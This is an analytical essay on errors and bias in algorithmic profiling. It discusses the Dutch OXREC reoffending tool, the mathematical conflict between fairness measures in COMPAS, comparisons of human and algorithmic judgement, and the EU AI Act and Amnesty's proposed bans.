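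Other faults in OXREC are closer to what she describes. Its weights came from data on Swedish prisoners between 2001 and 2009, but the Dutch service also applied them to people who were not in prison and to suspects who had not been convicted. Eleven of its thirteen variables had different definitions in the two countries. In Sweden, for example, having a job meant paid work, while the Dutch definition also included volunteering and looking after one's children. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, OXREC's ability to rank reoffenders above other people fell from 0.75 in Sweden to 0.68 in the Netherlands. Moving a tool to a new population can create what Friedman and Nissenbaum call emergent bias.

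OXREC also shows how an attempt to avoid bias can go wrong. The original formula included migration background, which the Dutch service tried to leave out by giving everyone 30.75% of the weight for being a migrant, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had been migrants. The service also kept income and a neighbourhood score, which can stand in for ethnicity. It could have removed migration background properly by recalculating all the weights from Dutch data, which it had been collecting since 2018.

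The Dutch government told the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2026) that using neighbourhood and income could be justified under strict conditions and that an investigation would look for discriminatory elements in OXREC. The justice ministry (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid) reported that the tool was paused but would return after all the improvements were made. Barassi distrusts this kind of promise, though repairing the code and retraining the formula would clearly improve OXREC.

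Santoro (2026) argues in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?* that different kinds of AI failure need different repairs. Some failures come from bad information. In February 2026 an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed 165 people. According to a preliminary military investigation, an intelligence database had wrongly listed the school as a military site. Santoro points out that a human consulting the database would have made the same mistake, so the remedy is to check and update such records. A flawed system can also draw bad conclusions from good information. It might correctly detect fighters using one civilian vehicle and then treat all similar vehicles as targets. Better records would not prevent that, so developers would have to test and redesign the system.

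The swapped formulas in OXREC fit neither description, because the suspects' answers and the published formulas could both be right while the code was wrong. Santoro accepts that his distinction is only a "first cut", and he would separate out opacity and the uncertainty inherent in all statistical prediction. Barassi's term, the human error in AI, covers all of these failures and conveys how many things can go wrong, but it doesn't help a probation service work out which of them it can fix.

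### Why fairness measures conflict

A mathematical result partly supports Barassi. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black people but only 23% of white people as higher risk. Its maker replied that Black and white defendants rated as higher risk reoffended at similar rates. Both are reasonable measures of fairness, but COMPAS met only the one its maker used.

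Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, then proved that such conflicts are usually unavoidable. Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 1,000 people each. In both groups, 70% of the people it flags reoffend, and it flags 70% of those who reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| People flagged | 500 | 200 |
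| Flagged, and reoffend | 350 | 140 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 150 | 60 |
| All who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

The false positive rate is the share of people flagged among those who do not reoffend. Someone in group A who will stay out of trouble is four times as likely to be flagged as a similar person in group B, although the tool is equally accurate by the other two measures. The general formula is:

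False positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s

Here p is the share of the group who reoffend, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and s is the share of reoffenders the tool flags. If v and s are the same in both groups but p is not, the false positive rates must differ unless v is 1, meaning the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

Developers can equalise the false positive rates only by giving up something else. If they raised group B's rate to 30% and still flagged 140 of its reoffenders, they would wrongly flag 240 people instead of 60, and only 37% of those flagged would reoffend. To lower group A's rate without a better tool, they would have to flag fewer people in that group and miss more of its reoffenders.

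So no tool can be unbiased by all of these measures at once when groups reoffend at different rates and prediction is imperfect. This supports Barassi's view that companies shouldn't promise unbiased algorithms, but for a different reason from hers, because the conflict would remain even if the data were flawless and the developers were free of cultural influence. It would also affect a judge who made the same predictions without a computer. Debiasing can still help, since a more accurate tool can reduce wrongful flags in both groups.

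Barassi's argument is relevant to where the 500 and the 200 came from. Courts and developers usually count new arrests or convictions, because they can't observe reoffending itself. Suppose that 500 people in each group reoffend, but the police catch all of them in group A and only 200 in group B. The recorded difference between the groups would then come entirely from policing, and developers could not discover this by checking the tool against the same police records. NIST can measure errors in face recognition because it knows who is in each photograph. To check police data in a similar way, researchers need a source outside the police, such as surveys that ask people about their own drug use or about crimes committed against them.

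## How have scholars, campaigners and lawmakers responded?

Mike Ananny and Simogne Hudson of the University of Southern California agree with much of Barassi's argument. In their introduction to the collection on technological errors, they use her 2024 article to explain why systems that promise humanlike knowledge repeat old misunderstandings. They add that some errors "may be impossible to correct" because of the flawed thinking behind a system, too little investment in its maintenance, behaviour that nobody can govern, and the complicated settings in which people use it.

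Barassi's argument is mostly about flawed thinking. Poor maintenance is easier to change, because a company can start paying people to look after software it has neglected. Ananny and Hudson's example is "DLL hell", a problem with files that many Windows programs share. Microsoft failed to maintain the files, programmers altered them, and non-standard versions spread until the programs that needed them became unstable. Fixing this takes money and staff, not a deeper understanding of people, and so does fixing the swapped formulas in OXREC, the Dutch tool for predicting reoffending.

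Some companies may not want to fix the errors. In the same collection, Eugene Jang describes healthcare companies that knowingly use faulty decision software for financial gain. Ananny and Hudson also cite a lawsuit alleging that the American insurer UnitedHealth used a model with a 90% error rate to deny care. If that is true, the errors saved the insurer money and could have continued even if its engineers knew how to remove them.

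The entrepreneur Lorna Goulden was more hopeful than Barassi at the June 2024 conference of the Human Error Project. She thought more technology could solve the problem, including tools that give people control over their data or help developers protect privacy. Such tools might help someone correct a data broker's label, but they would have done little for Robin Pocornie, a Black student in Amsterdam whose case came up at the same event. She needed exam software that had been tested on darker skin. Her university's software reported "No Face found" until she shone a lamp into her face, and she had to keep the lamp there for the whole exam.

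### What journalists and campaigners think

Barassi's team also studied how other Europeans make sense of AI errors. Barassi writes in *AI Errors?* that the team analysed 520 articles from 15 general-interest newspapers in Britain, France and Germany between February 2020 and February 2022.

According to Patra, the journalists repeatedly asked, as Barassi does, whether algorithms can grasp the variety of human experience. But they also wrote about AI's power with awe and fear, and this sensational coverage crowded out reporting on inequality and human rights. They often compared AI's errors with human ones and stressed the importance of keeping a "human in the loop" to check what a system produces.

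The analysis was largely qualitative, so it is better evidence of which themes recurred than of how common they were. The articles also predate ChatGPT. In the later *There's a Struggle over AI and Journalism Is at the Center*, Di Salvo saw more critical coverage slowly emerging, such as an investigation by the American news site The Markup into predictive policing software that failed to predict crimes. By then the team had begun interviewing European journalists who specialise in AI's failures. These journalists saw AI errors as serious and as a sign of social conflicts to come. The team chose them for their critical work, so their agreement is weak evidence of what journalists in general think.

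For the second study, the team interviewed activists and representatives of European digital rights organisations. Scharenberg (2024) says in *Civil Society's Struggle Against Algorithmic Injustice in Europe* that the study covers how these groups understand AI errors and what they do about them. In an earlier paper, *Algorithmic Resistance in Europe and the Question of Collective Agency*, Scharenberg and Barassi (2022) used ten interviews and ten campaign websites to identify three strategies: teaching people about algorithms, pushing for regulation and holding the users of algorithms to account.

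Scharenberg and Di Salvo (2024) summarise the later findings in *Why AI bias is a systemic rather than a technological problem*, a version of The Conversation's *AI bias*. Most interviewees thought AI could often be racist, discriminatory and reductionist in making sense of people. Many saw its errors as symptoms of social problems older than the technology. Some avoided the term "AI" and spoke of "advanced statistics" or "automated decision making", terms that make the systems sound less impressive.

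Organisations disagreed about the law. Some wanted to ban certain uses of AI, such as face recognition in public places, and several had worked on the EU's AI Act, in some cases to close loopholes. Others doubted that regulation alone could solve the problems. A group could consistently hold both views, since a ban on face recognition would not prevent police from stopping people because of their race.

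Scharenberg and Di Salvo conclude that what needs fixing is systemic inequality, "not a technological bug in the system". Their conclusion is too general, because OXREC's swapped formulas were such a bug. Their view is also more hopeful than Barassi's. If inequality causes the errors, a fairer society should have fewer of them, but her claim that every system carries its makers' culture would hold even in a perfectly equal society.

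Their article also mentions a Canadian airline whose chatbot gave a customer bad advice. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but lost and had to pay compensation. The ruling moved the cost of the mistake from the customer to the company without requiring anyone to make the chatbot accurate. Barassi's proposal to coexist with error doesn't settle who should pay, and a similar rule for profiling would fill part of that gap.

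### Do people judge better?

The journalists have faith in human oversight, but Barassi's research cannot establish whether people would judge more accurately than AI. She studied how profiles might misrepresent people and did not compare those profiles with the judgements of the officials, doctors or employers who would otherwise decide.

Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, argues in *Imperfect Oracle* (2025) that AI can avoid two faults in human judgement. One is bias, by which he means systematic error in a predictable direction. The other is noise, or unwanted variation, as when the same person decides differently on Monday and on Friday. He gives his main example in a lecture, *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (Blog of the APA, 2023).

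Jon Kleinberg and colleagues built an algorithm that used the information judges had at bail hearings to predict which American defendants would flee or commit crimes if released before trial. They estimated that it could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without more crime. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, more than half failed to return to court and 62.7% were rearrested.

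These gains are estimates, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if free. Rearrests also depend partly on whom the police watch, though this affects missed court dates much less. Even so, the judges gave too much weight to the current charge, treating high-risk people as safe if the charge was minor and low-risk people as dangerous if it was serious. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan found that judges also responded to mugshots and were more likely to release people who looked well-groomed or had fuller faces. Barassi objects to software that reads emotions from faces, but these judges also drew conclusions from faces.

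Sunstein agrees with Barassi that prediction has limits. He says algorithms do better than people across large populations, but "they do not know what will happen in individual cases". He cites an experiment in which about 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 unknown songs and download them. Half of them chose independently. The others were split into eight groups and could see how often people in their own group had downloaded each song. In these groups, early downloads, which depended partly on luck, had a large effect on which songs became popular, and the same song could succeed in one group and fail in another. The best songs rarely did very badly, but almost any result was possible for most songs.

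No amount of information about the songs would have revealed who would download one first. Sunstein thinks love affairs and revolutions are hard to predict for similar reasons, and these limits apply to human forecasters too. This implies, contrary to the thrust of Barassi's argument, that an inaccurate profile may still be better than human judgment. An insurer or a court has to judge people somehow, so its software's mistakes need to be compared with the mistakes people would make.

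Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), call this reasoning the "Awful Human Argument" and consider it far too optimistic for decisions about people. They argue that machines give more weight to what is easy to measure. A law school might program an algorithm to find applicants who will pass the bar exam and earn a high salary. The algorithm would overlook someone who wants to work for a charity, or who would pass with better teaching. Some decisions also have no correct answer. An algorithm can estimate whether someone will reoffend, but it cannot settle how much that should affect the sentence. The sentence itself may change whether the person reoffends, since education in prison makes reoffending less likely.

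Their account of what data leaves out is very close to Barassi's, but part of it is out of date. Language models can now use long interviews in addition to test scores, as Park and colleagues showed in their simulations. The objection about sentencing does not depend on the technology and is still a good one.

They also point out that an algorithm repeats its bias on a scale no individual could match. Suppose 1,000 qualified people apply to the same three employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 30% of them. If the employers' mistakes are unrelated, only about 27 people are rejected by all three, but if they all use the same software and it makes the same mistakes each time, 300 are. Both cases produce 900 wrong rejections, so comparing accuracy would not reveal the difference.

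Consistency also makes mistakes easier to find. The Dutch inspectorate could run every possible combination of answers through OXREC, but nobody can do that with a judge. Sunstein similarly says that we would not know about the judges' biases without the algorithm.

Solove and Matsumi doubt that combining people and machines works well, because people tend to trust automated advice too much and overlook its errors. They cite an experiment in which Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača gave participants the warnings about COMPAS that Wisconsin's highest court requires for judges. The warnings had "no significant effect" on the participants' decisions.

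People can also go wrong by rejecting good advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did at least as well. A human check probably helps most when the person has information the system lacks, as with the footage in Porcha Woodruff's case.

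None of this shows that human assessors make fewer errors than profiling systems, and Solove and Matsumi don't claim that they do. They write that "awful humans produce awful results", with or without a machine. Barassi's own premise that everyone interprets other people through their own culture makes the comparison harder for her, because it also applies to judges and benefits officers. She could reply that people can question an official and ask for reasons, but this argument is about accountability and works only if the official gives the real reasons.

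### Learning from disasters

Barassi doubts that AI failure is mainly something to learn from, whereas Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) think AI developers have learned too little. Their paper, *Unsafe at any AUC*, appeared in the same journal as her 2024 article. The AUC in the title is the ranking score on which OXREC did worse in the Netherlands than in Sweden.

Kroll and colleagues argue that people knew about the hazards behind disasters such as the nuclear accident at Chernobyl, the gas leak at Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger but, for social, political and economic reasons, did not act on them. Before the Challenger launch, for instance, engineers had warned that cold weather could affect the seals in its rocket boosters. This argument contradicts the common view that such disasters are freak accidents that nobody could have foreseen in such complex systems.

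They agree with Barassi that failure has social causes and that better components alone will not prevent it. This leads her to doubt that people can predict failure, but they want organisations to become better at recognising and communicating risks, and to keep track of who is responsible for each requirement. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, similarly suggests in *AI bias isn't just an error in the algorithm* that organisations could make a particular person accountable for reviewing risks, responding to incidents and monitoring systems in use.

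On this point Kroll and colleagues have the better argument, because an organisation can act on a warning without a complete theory of what went wrong. Their comparison has a weakness, though, because a space shuttle breaking apart is obvious, while someone who never hears back about a job may not know that software rejected them. Companies can learn from errors like these only if they look for them, for example by interviewing some rejected applicants.

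### What the EU's AI Act bans and restricts

The AI Act, which Barassi had welcomed as a proposal, entered into force in August 2024, and the EU has already postponed much of it. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes the amendments, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The Act's main rules on profiling and emotion recognition are:

| Rule | Applies from |
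|---|---|
| Ban on predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for standalone high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit, policing and migration | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into products | 2 August 2028 |

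The dates come from Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The duties for standalone systems were originally due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to allow more time to write the technical standards that explain how companies can comply. A company that follows the published standards will be presumed to have met the corresponding duties. The delay supports Barassi's doubts about implementation, but it does not show whether the rules will work once they apply.

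Lawmakers accepted an argument much like hers when they banned some uses of emotion recognition. The Act's preamble cites serious concerns about the science, because the expression of emotion varies between cultures and situations, and even within one person. A European school could not lawfully use software like 4 Little Trees to monitor its pupils' feelings. Yet the Act allows emotion recognition in many other places, usually as a high-risk use. The scientific concerns apply as much in a shop as in a classroom, so they can't alone explain the difference. The preamble also mentions the imbalance of power at work and in education, where people can't easily refuse.

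The word "solely" narrows the ban on predicting crime. Police may still use software to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. A tool such as OXREC, which considers people's criminal records and assists probation officers, would probably count as high-risk rather than banned.

The Act assumes that developers of high-risk systems can reduce errors but not eliminate them. They must look for biases that could lead to discrimination, achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This approach is closer to Barassi's view than to the industry promises she criticises. The Act also relies on human oversight. It requires developers to help overseers stay aware that they may trust the system too much, but the COMPAS experiment suggests that awareness alone will achieve little.

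The 2026 amendments rely more on technical correction. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain biases. Developers often need such data because they can't compare error rates between ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to which group. But testing for bias this way also means collecting or inferring more sensitive information about people, and Barassi objects to how much companies already hold.

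Campaigners questioned from the start whether technical corrections would be enough. *Beyond Debiasing*, a 2021 report by the European digital rights network EDRi, criticised EU policy documents for treating discrimination by AI too much as a technical problem.

### Amnesty's call for a wider ban

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) goes much further than the AI Act. It covers risk profiling, which Amnesty defines as estimating how likely people are to break a law or rule. Amnesty surveyed academic research from several disciplines, spoke to experts and drew on more than a decade of investigations. The examples come from nine countries, including the Netherlands, Denmark, Australia and Chile.

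Amnesty found that governments often train these systems on administrative records collected for other purposes, and that developers rely on stand-in measures such as rearrest. People a system wrongly flags may face false accusations, lose benefits or fall into debt, and secrecy makes the decisions hard to challenge. Amnesty also found remarkably little published evidence that the systems work.

Like Barassi, Amnesty concludes that neither technical measures nor more data can completely remove the biases in such records. Even flawless data would not help if a government aimed the system mainly at marginalised people, for instance by looking for fraud only among benefit claimants.

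Amnesty wants states to prohibit risk profiling in law enforcement, migration and social security. This demand implies that nobody can fix the errors well enough for such serious decisions. For profiling in other fields, Amnesty asks for safeguards, including transparency, accountability and redress. These imply that errors will continue but that institutions can limit the harm.

Prohibition is easier to justify in welfare fraud detection than in bail decisions. A benefits office can investigate concrete evidence, such as an undeclared wage, and check other claims at random, so it doesn't have to predict who will cheat. A judge deciding on bail has to make a prediction with or without software, and the judges in Kleinberg and colleagues' study predicted less well than the algorithm.
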